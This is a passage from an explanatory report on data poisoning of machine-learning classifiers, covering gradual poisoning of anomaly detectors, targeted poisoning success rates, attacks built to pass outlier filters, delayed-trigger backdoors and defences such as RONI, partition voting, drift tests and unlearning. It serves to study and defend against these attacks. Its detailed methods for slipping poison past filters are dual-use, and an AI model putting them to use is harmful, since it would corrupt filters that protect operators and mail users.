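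For real data with many features, Suya and colleagues could prove only an upper limit on the damage. Like Steinhardt and colleagues' formula, it adds the clean loss to the share of poison times the loss of an extreme example. The actual damage can be far below this limit, so the main evidence for the three properties is how well they match the experiments. Those experiments cover only seven datasets, two of them nearly the same, and the "robust" datasets have resisted only the attacks researchers have tried.

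Further tests support the theory but do not settle it. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks of varying quality. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between each ratio and the rise in error. They also added the two outlier rules to the Enron filter, which narrowed the permitted range and raised the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11. Poison still raised the error rate by 25.6 percentage points, compared with 31.9 without the rules. The first ratio stayed at 1.18, which suggests that limiting what poison may look like is not enough when the classes overlap.

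### Slow poisoning over many rounds

All these limits apply to a single round of training. If the operator retrains regularly, the attacker can move the classifier a little in each round, and may succeed with examples that look only slightly unusual when they arrive.

Consider a detector that keeps a moving average of normal behaviour and accepts any measurement within a distance r of it. The average starts at 0, which is also the true average of honest measurements. In every update, a share ν of the new data comes from the attacker, who places it right at the edge of the accepted region, on the side towards his goal. If the average is now at c, his data is at c + r. The detector gives the new data a weight a and the old average a weight 1 − a, so

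new average = (1 − a)·c + a·ν·(c + r)

The honest measurements add nothing to this sum because they average 0, but they pull c back towards 0. The average stops moving when c = ν(c + r), that is, at

c = νr/(1 − ν)

With ν = 10%, the average settles at 0.11r no matter how many rounds the attacker continues. The weight a affects only how quickly the average approaches this value. With a = 0.1, the shift is 0.07r after ten rounds and almost the full 0.11r after fifty.

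| Attacker's share of each update | Final shift of the average | Furthest accepted point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01r | 1.01r |
| 10% | 0.11r | 1.11r |
| 25% | 0.33r | 1.33r |
| 50% | 1r | 2r |
| 75% | 3r | 4r |

To get a measurement at 2r accepted, the attacker therefore has to supply half the data. If he supplies all of it, no honest data pulls the average back, so it moves by a·r in every round and he can eventually reach any target. As in Kearns and Li's formula, ν/(1 − ν) is the number of poisoned examples per honest one, but here it multiplies a distance instead of giving an error rate.

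The model omits several effects that could help the attacker. Once the average has moved, some honest measurements on the far side may fall outside the accepted region. If the detector then excludes them, the remaining honest data no longer averages 0 and counteracts the attack less. The model also keeps r fixed, whereas an operator might widen the region to stop the false alarms. Finally, it doesn't include chance variation, which could briefly carry the average past 0.11r.

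Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse this kind of detector in full and reach the same broad conclusion. An attacker who controls all the traffic can poison the detector effectively, and according to *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, the amount of data he needs grows only linearly. If he controls only a limited percentage of the training data, there is a strict upper bound on how far he can move the detector. Kloft and Laskov also show that he is restricted when the operator caps the false positive rate, since moving the accepted region away from honest traffic causes false alarms. In their experiments on real web traffic and real exploits, the measured progress of the attacks came close to the theoretical bounds.

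Other detectors learn more complicated patterns than a single average. Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied one that monitored a backbone network, which carries traffic between smaller networks. It used principal component analysis to learn how traffic on the links normally varied together, and raised an alarm when traffic departed from that pattern. The attacker added increasing amounts of traffic each week. As the detector was retrained, it gradually came to classify this variation as normal and became much more likely to miss a later denial-of-service attack.

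Kravchik and colleagues ran a similar attack on neural networks that monitor industrial plants, the kind of detector in NIST's example of corrupted sensors. They moved the poisoned readings in small steps from normal operation towards the planned attack, so that each retrained detector would accept the next step. These experiments show that gradual attacks can work on more realistic detectors, but the formula νr/(1 − ν) doesn't apply to them, because neither has a single average and radius.

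### Why some inputs are easier to poison than others

An attacker who cares about one input may need much less poison than someone who wants to damage the whole classifier. Suya and colleagues describe the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022. It states that, for a given input, a dataset of N examples can tolerate roughly N/n poisoned ones, where n is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner would need to get that input right. Ignoring constant factors, a dataset of 50,000 pictures could withstand about 500 poisoned ones if the target takes 100 examples to learn, but only ten if it takes 5,000. In practice n is usually unknown, so nobody can use the formula directly.

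Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much the difficulty of targeted poisoning varies. They took 100 test pictures of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to make a network misclassify each picture as each of the nine other classes. The attacker imperceptibly altered 1% of the training pictures and left their labels correct. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the type of network and how the victim would train it. The researchers repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times.

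The attacks succeeded 78.9% of the time on average, but few had a success rate close to that. The attack worked every time in 58.7% of cases and less than 40% of the time in 17.4%.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which pictures would be harder to attack. They trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each picture was classified correctly throughout training. The planes classified correctly most often were misclassified as intended in 47.3% of attacks, and those classified correctly least often in 93.8%. One car that the clean networks almost always recognised was misclassified as intended in only 22% of attacks. For another car the figure was 99%, but even the clean networks had recognised it less than 3% of the time.

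The difference was clearer when the attacker had less poison. These are the success rates for pictures of dogs.

| Share of training pictures altered | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs with the best records | 96% | 74% | 59% | 26% |
| Dogs with the worst records | 99% | 96% | 95% | 66% |

A network's confidence at the end of training is a poor substitute for this record. In one test, clean networks were over 99.8% confident about two groups of planes, but the attack succeeded on 47% of the group they had recognised almost throughout training and 91% of the group they had taken longer to learn.

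The record mainly separates extreme cases. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for a different attack. It also failed on a dataset with 200 classes, where the pictures with the worst records were sometimes the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues think the network had too few examples to learn each class properly. Success also depends on which wrong class the attacker chooses. For ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% to 93% across these classes.

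Label flipping can require even fewer changes. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and puts the target in the class the attacker wants. In one case, the target was a handwritten 0 and the training set had 1,404 examples. Relabeling two other 0s as 4s was enough to let a straight boundary put the target among the 4s.

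This proves that such a classifier exists, but the victim's training might produce a different one that also fits the altered labels and still classifies the digit correctly. Gupta and colleagues checked how often retraining on altered labels produced the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | Training examples | Labels changed, on average | Wanted answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 11 (0.8%) | 17% |
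| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 38 (2.9%) | 55% |
| Income from census data | 80,136 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 33% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6,920 | 1,758 (25%) | 99% |

The numbers of changed labels are upper bounds because finding the true minimum is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset. To get an upper bound, the researchers add copies of the target with the wanted label until the copies outnumber the training examples, then train a classifier on the result. They then count the original examples it misclassifies, whose labels the attacker would have to change.

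That count includes examples that a linear classifier would get wrong even without an attack. For the film reviews, much of the 25% may be due to a straight boundary fitting the data badly, so the high figure isn't good evidence that the reviews are hard to poison. This is less of a problem for the digits, but changing an average of 11 labels produced the answer the attacker wanted only about one time in six.

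## Detecting and limiting the damage

The damage an attacker can do depends largely on how much of the training data they control, so the earliest defence is to keep that share small. Operators can also look for poison before training, use training methods that limit its influence, test the new classifier before release, and repair it afterwards.

### Limiting what one source can contribute

Bursztein advises operators to make sure a small group of users or IP addresses can't supply a large fraction of the training data. An operator can cap the number of examples accepted from each source, or give each additional example from a source less weight. If the nth report from an account counts as 1/n of a report, 1,000 reports from one account count as about 7.5. But if an attacker sends one report from each of 1,000 accounts, the reports still count as 1,000.

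With a cap of 100 messages per address, the attacker who needed more than five million messages to skew DeepQuarantine would have to use more than 50,000 addresses. He could use a botnet, as Securelist points out, or buy accounts and IP addresses. Bursztein describes busy black markets in both, which grew partly because so many companies limit what each account or address can do. Caps therefore make an attack more expensive but don't prevent it. They also exclude honest data, because an administrator who reports phishing on behalf of 10,000 employees may look just like an attacker with one busy account.

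Operators can also check where feedback comes from. Bursztein recommends verifying that it is authentic and combining it with other signals before penalising anyone. A "Not Spam" click might count for less if the account is a day old and has never received other mail. Checking feedback doesn't help against the DeepQuarantine attack, which uses none.

OWASP recommends protecting stored data by restricting access, logging suspicious changes such as edits outside office hours, and checking each item's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Hashes matter most for datasets that list the web addresses of pictures instead of containing the pictures, because the picture at an address can change after someone has approved it. Checking the hash detects the change, but not poison that was already there when the operator first calculated the hash.

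### Filtering out unusual examples

An operator might delete outliers before training, expecting harmful examples to look unusual because poison that resembles honest data has little effect on a classifier. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested this defense in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* by building attacks designed to pass five common filters.

| Filter | What it deletes | How poison can pass |
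|---|---|---|
| Distance | Examples far from the average of their class | Stay just inside the permitted distance |
| Slab | Examples far from that average along the line between the two classes' averages | Stay just inside the permitted distance |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Make the poisoned model fit them well |
| Singular value decomposition | Examples that don't match the data's main patterns | Form a cluster large enough to become a main pattern |
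| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Place several poisoned examples close together |

Clustering the poison doesn't weaken the attack in these settings. For an SVM or logistic regression with two classes, the researchers prove that two distinct examples, one for each class and repeated as often as necessary, can produce any classifier that more varied poison could. The proof assumes that the filter's permitted region is convex and doesn't change. The attacker can hide the repetition by adding a little noise to each copy.

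Their fastest attack starts by choosing the bad weights that the victim should learn. The attacker gets these decoy weights by training on the clean data plus some test examples with the wrong labels. He then looks for poison that makes the decoy weights the best solution to the victim's training problem. Leaving out the penalty for complicated rules, this requires

Σ (gradients of clean examples) + Σ (gradients of poisoned examples) = 0

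with all the gradients calculated at the decoy weights. The clean data pulls the weights back towards a good classifier, and the poison has to pull equally hard the other way. Because the attacker knows in advance roughly which model the victim will learn, he can also choose poison that this model will fit well, which gets it past the loss filter. On the Enron spam data, the attack took 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17%. An attack that followed the gradient step by step took 286 minutes.

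Each filter deleted the most unusual 5% of each class, but with three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones, the attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. Older attacks that weren't designed to evade defences all failed against the filters, so a filter may still stop a careless attacker.

The researchers gave their attacker the clean training data, the test set and the victim's training procedure, and they attacked only linear classifiers. They also tested each filter on its own. Combining several might work better, although the 27-second attack was designed to pass the first three filters in the table at once. A person reading the poisoned messages might find them strange, because the attack only has to produce plausible word counts, not sentences.

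Filtering can discard useful data even when there is no attack. An operator who always deletes the most unusual 5% of a million unpoisoned messages loses 50,000 of them. These may include the first messages of a new phishing campaign or the first delivery notices from a new courier firm, which the operator is retraining the classifier to recognize.

### RONI and dynamic thresholds

An operator can measure whether a training example harms the classifier, rather than whether it looks strange. Nelson and colleagues proposed this in 2008 as Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. To test a candidate message, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the filter's existing pool of mail. They trained SpamBayes on the 20 messages with and without the candidate and compared the results on the validation messages. They did this for five draws and averaged the change.

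In their experiment, every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in each validation set. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between those figures would have rejected all the attack messages and none of the ordinary spam.

The researchers called these results preliminary. They tested RONI only on spam, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would reject unusual legitimate mail. The test is also sensitive because each candidate makes up almost 5% of a small training set. If an attacker split the dictionary among 20 messages, each might do no more harm than ordinary spam. The pool also needs to be mostly clean, since RONI evaluates each new message against it.

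RONI failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack damages the filter's verdict on a message that hasn't arrived yet, and the validation messages may not resemble that message. RONI has the same weakness against attacks on one firm. If the firm sends 0.1% of all mail, a random sample of 50 messages will include any of its mail only about one time in 20.

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poison in and moving the cut-offs. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the filter may still rank most spam above most legitimate mail. To find new cut-offs, the researchers trained on half the data, scored the other half and calculated

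g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

If the filter used a single cut-off at t, g(t) would be the share of its mistakes that were missed spam. The lower cut-off was set where g(t) was 0.05 or 0.10, and the upper one where it was 0.95 or 0.90.

With these dynamic thresholds, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But even with 1% poison, it marked almost all spam as unsure, so users would have to sort out most of the spam themselves.

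### Ignoring the examples that fit worst

Some methods try to find poisoned examples during training. One minimises a trimmed loss, which is the sum of the losses on all training examples except the k with the highest losses. The training software fits a model, sets aside those k examples, refits the model to the rest and repeats until the selection stops changing.

Trimming works well if honest examples outnumber the poison wherever the two conflict. In the earlier example of a bank's mail, 90 honest copies of a message and 16 copies falsely labelled "spam" gave a spam score of about 0.15. At that score, each false copy has a loss of 1.89 and each honest one a loss of 0.16. Trimming the 16 copies with the highest loss would remove all the false ones, and the score would fall back towards zero.

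If the attacker adds 811 false copies, the score is 0.90. The honest copies have a loss of 2.30 and the false ones 0.11, so trimming removes the bank's real messages first. An attacker who imitates a small firm can easily outnumber its genuine mail while supplying a small share of the whole dataset, and trimming could then make the damage worse.

The attacks by Koh and colleagues raise a similar problem for defending against broad attacks. They show that poison doesn't need a high loss under the model it produces, so if that model is fitted first, trimming may start by removing honest examples. In one experiment, their loss filter reduced the error caused by an attack by only a couple of percentage points. The filter trims only once, though, so their results don't directly measure repeated trimming.

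The operator also has to choose k without knowing how much poison there is. If k is too small, some poison stays in the training data. If it is too large, the method discards legitimate examples that are hard to classify, which are often the most useful for training.

### Letting separately trained models vote

An operator can also train many models on separate parts of the data and use their most common answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this method to prove that a limited amount of poison can't change a particular answer. Scholten and Günnemann's protection for conformal prediction, described earlier, relies on the same principle.

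A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts based only on its content. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. Adding a poisoned example therefore can't move any other example to a different part. The operator trains one model on each part and gives each new input the answer with the most votes, so one added example can change only one model's vote.

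Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that a message is legitimate. If an attacker adds 19 poisoned examples, he can change at most 19 votes, which leaves the result at 51 to 49. A twentieth could produce a tie, and the answer would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. So 19 added examples can't change the answer, whatever they contain. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is safe against

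(n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2

added examples, rounded down. Removing an example counts the same as adding one. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because its new content may put it in a different part, so the same 70–30 vote is safe against only nine altered examples.

The guarantee covers only 19 poisoned examples, far fewer than the attacks described earlier use. One per cent of 50,000 training examples is 500, about 26 times as many. An attacker who knows the assignment rule could send at least 23 poisoned examples to each of 21 models, enough models to reverse the vote. The attack might still fail, since the poison might not change every model's vote, but the guarantee no longer applies. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models can't guarantee safety against more than 50 poisoned examples.

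Using more models raises this maximum but leaves each model with less training data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the largest number of examples an attacker could add or remove with the method still guaranteeing a correct answer for half the test images.

| Task | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guarantee for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
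| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are so easy to learn that a model trained on 20 of them is right half the time, and a vote among 3,000 such models is accurate. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee protects against poisoning of only nine of the 50,000 training examples, and the operator must accept a classifier that gets about three pictures in ten wrong. With 1,000 models, the vote is right on fewer than half the pictures, so no guarantee can cover half of them.

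The method does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn what pictures look like from the whole dataset without labels, and use labels only from its own part to name the classes. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and half the pictures were safe against 392 changed labels, or 0.8% of the training set. This version would suit an operator who trusts the messages but not the people labelling them.

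Rare kinds of input are a problem for any version of this defense that splits the training examples among models. If a firm has 50 messages in the training data and the operator trains 100 models, at least half the models will be trained on none of the firm's mail. Their votes on that mail may be less reliable even when nobody is attacking.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true, partition voting's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that the models learn from as few examples as possible. Large improvements would then have to come from models that need less data.

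### Testing the new version before release

Bursztein recommends keeping a "golden dataset" of normal content and known attacks that every new classifier must classify accurately before release. Because the operator chooses and labels this data separately, attackers can't poison it through ordinary traffic. Testing on it can reveal broad damage immediately, but not damage to a firm whose mail isn't in the dataset.

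The test set also goes out of date, and Securelist asks how long such a dataset can remain current when the data keeps changing. A new classifier that handles this month's mail well might do worse on last year's test messages, so an operator who insists on a high score on them could end up releasing an outdated filter. Adding recent messages solves this, but someone has to check their labels, or poisoned messages will get into the test set too.

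An operator can compare the new classifier with the old one without having correct labels. In one form of dark launch, both classify the same live traffic, but only the old one's verdicts take effect. The operator can also try the new version on part of the traffic (A/B testing) or on past data (backtesting). The results show which verdicts have changed, but someone still has to decide whether the changes are improvements. Testing also delays the update, leaving the old filter to handle new phishing campaigns for longer.

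To compare two versions, Kaspersky's researchers run the old and new models on legitimate mail and calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores. For two samples of n scores, sorted from lowest to highest, this is

W = (1/n) Σ |old score − new score|

where each pair of scores has the same rank. Suppose the sample contains 10,000 messages, and the new model raises the scores of one firm's ten messages from 0.02 to 0.95 but leaves the rest unchanged. W is then 10 × 0.93/10,000, or 0.00093. If those scores had risen only to 0.03, W would be 0.00001. A test that only counts how many scores lie on each side of a given point could find the same gap of ten messages in both cases.

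Ordinary retraining also changes scores, so the operator has to know how large W normally is. Kaspersky's researchers estimated this by repeatedly sampling the predictions of models trained on clean data from different periods. They treated a new model as suspicious if its distance from the old one was significantly larger than normal.

The test found no significant difference between normal models but did find significant differences for the poisoned models, with one exception. Securelist concludes that the test can detect most attacks of this kind in time. It probably helps that the sample contains only legitimate mail, because this excludes the attacker's imitations, which are labelled "spam", and keeps the victim firm's real messages. An operator would need a similar test on known spam to detect an attack that gets spam accepted.

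The exception was the delayed backdoor, whose marker was a date one year away. No test message had that date, so the poisoned model gave them all normal scores. Dark launches and A/B tests miss this attack for the same reason. Securelist recommends searching the training data for possible markers instead.

### Checking each slice

An operator can look for narrow damage by calculating error rates for each sender, language or type of customer. In the earlier example, poisoning raised the error rate on one firm's mail from 1% to 90% but had little effect on overall accuracy. But if the test includes ten messages from the firm, the filter would almost certainly get no more than one wrong before the poisoning, and would get about nine wrong after it.

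Checking many slices produces false alarms. An operator who tests ten messages from each of 10,000 firms and investigates every firm with at least two mistakes would have about 43 false alarms per release at an error rate of 1%. Requiring three mistakes reduces this to about one, and a firm with a 90% error rate would still almost always trigger an alarm. Attacks that cause fewer errors would be harder to find, and the operator may not have ten messages from every firm.

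The operator should count abstentions as well as errors, since an attack may send all of a firm's mail to the fallback without causing a single wrong verdict. The test data must also exclude the attacker's imitations of the firm's mail. Otherwise, a filter that blocks both the imitations and the real mail will look accurate on that part of the data.

Choosing the slices is harder. An operator can list senders and languages, but the attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' work picked clusters that may have had no obvious description. A filter could fail on such a cluster while working on every group the operator thought to check.

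### Rolling back and retraining

If the operator finds the damage only after release, the quickest response is to restore an earlier version of the model. OWASP recommends deployment tools that make this possible. The earlier version won't recognise recent spam, and it may be slightly poisoned too if the attacker poisoned the data gradually over several months. The poisoned examples also remain in the stored training data, so the next scheduled retraining will bring the problem back unless the operator removes them.

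Retraining from scratch without the poisoned examples removes their influence completely, but only if the operator finds all of them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of the training data and found that retraining didn't remove the effects even after they deleted 80% of the poison. In a dataset of 50,000 pictures, that leaves 100 of the 500 poisoned ones. The results followed a similar pattern when only 0.2% of the data, also 100 pictures, was poisoned to begin with.

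*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) makes the same point about backdoors, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes it about manipulated data in general. An operator therefore needs to use the poison already found to look for more. This may be easy if the poisoned examples share a header or came from the same accounts, provided the operator recorded each example's source. Deleting everything that matches will also remove honest data, such as real messages from the firm the attacker imitated.

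### Removing poison from a trained model

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model's weights to remove the influence of chosen examples. Many were designed for people who want a company to delete their personal data. Researchers hope these methods can also remove the effects of poisoned examples.

Early results on unlearning flipped labels were mixed. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) found that unlearning reduced the damage but that no method removed it completely. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) claimed that its method recovered much of a network's lost accuracy, even when up to half the examples were poisoned.

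In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight leading unlearning methods and made the task unusually easy by specifying exactly which examples were poisoned. They used broad attacks, attacks on particular inputs, backdoors, and a harmless poison designed only to measure whether unlearning had worked. None of the methods could undo all the attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget, and the researchers concluded that unlearning currently offers little advantage over retraining.

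To make the harmless poison, they add a different pattern of random noise, ξ, to each chosen training picture and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they take the original picture and calculate g, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels. They then compute

I = (g · ξ)/(ε‖g‖)

where ε is the strength of the noise. If the model has kept no trace of the noise, I averages zero over all the pictures. If the average is clearly above zero, the unlearning was incomplete. An operator could use this to test an unlearning method before relying on it. Checking whether the model now gets the poisoned examples wrong is less informative, because unlearning can make a model worse without removing their influence.

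*MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method, PGU, could no longer maintain accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the number of flipped labels to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, concludes that existing methods often fail to remove behaviour caused by poisoned data.

A method that doesn't imitate retraining can have an advantage when the operator has found only some of the poison. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned pictures identified, but also made the model noticeably less accurate overall. It failed completely when they swapped the labels of half the pictures in two classes, such as cats and dogs. That attack is closer to model skewing, because it makes the network confuse ordinary pictures.

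*A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for models that learn from graphs, whose examples are linked. With only 5% of the manipulated data identified, its method recovered most of the performance of a model trained on fully corrected data, and did better than retraining without the identified examples. The links may make it easier to work out what else the manipulation affected, so the result may not carry over to a spam filter that judges each message separately.

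*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a faster repair for a model that summarises text. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the loss on the detected poison. Removing about 1,000 examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Every ten steps, the software checks the model on 500 clean examples and restores the previous version if quality has fallen below 95% of its original level. The method assumes that poisoned examples have distinctive losses, and an attacker like the one in Koh and colleagues' work would try to prevent that.

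Attackers can also slow down the repair. Some unlearning methods estimate how far the repaired model might differ from a retrained one, and trigger a full retraining if the estimate exceeds a limit. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld designed poison that pushes the estimate over the limit when the operator tries to delete it. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), this "slow-down attack" significantly impeded unlearning in experiments. An operator could save computing time by collecting deletions and retraining once a week, but any harmful examples among them would keep influencing the classifier until the next retraining.
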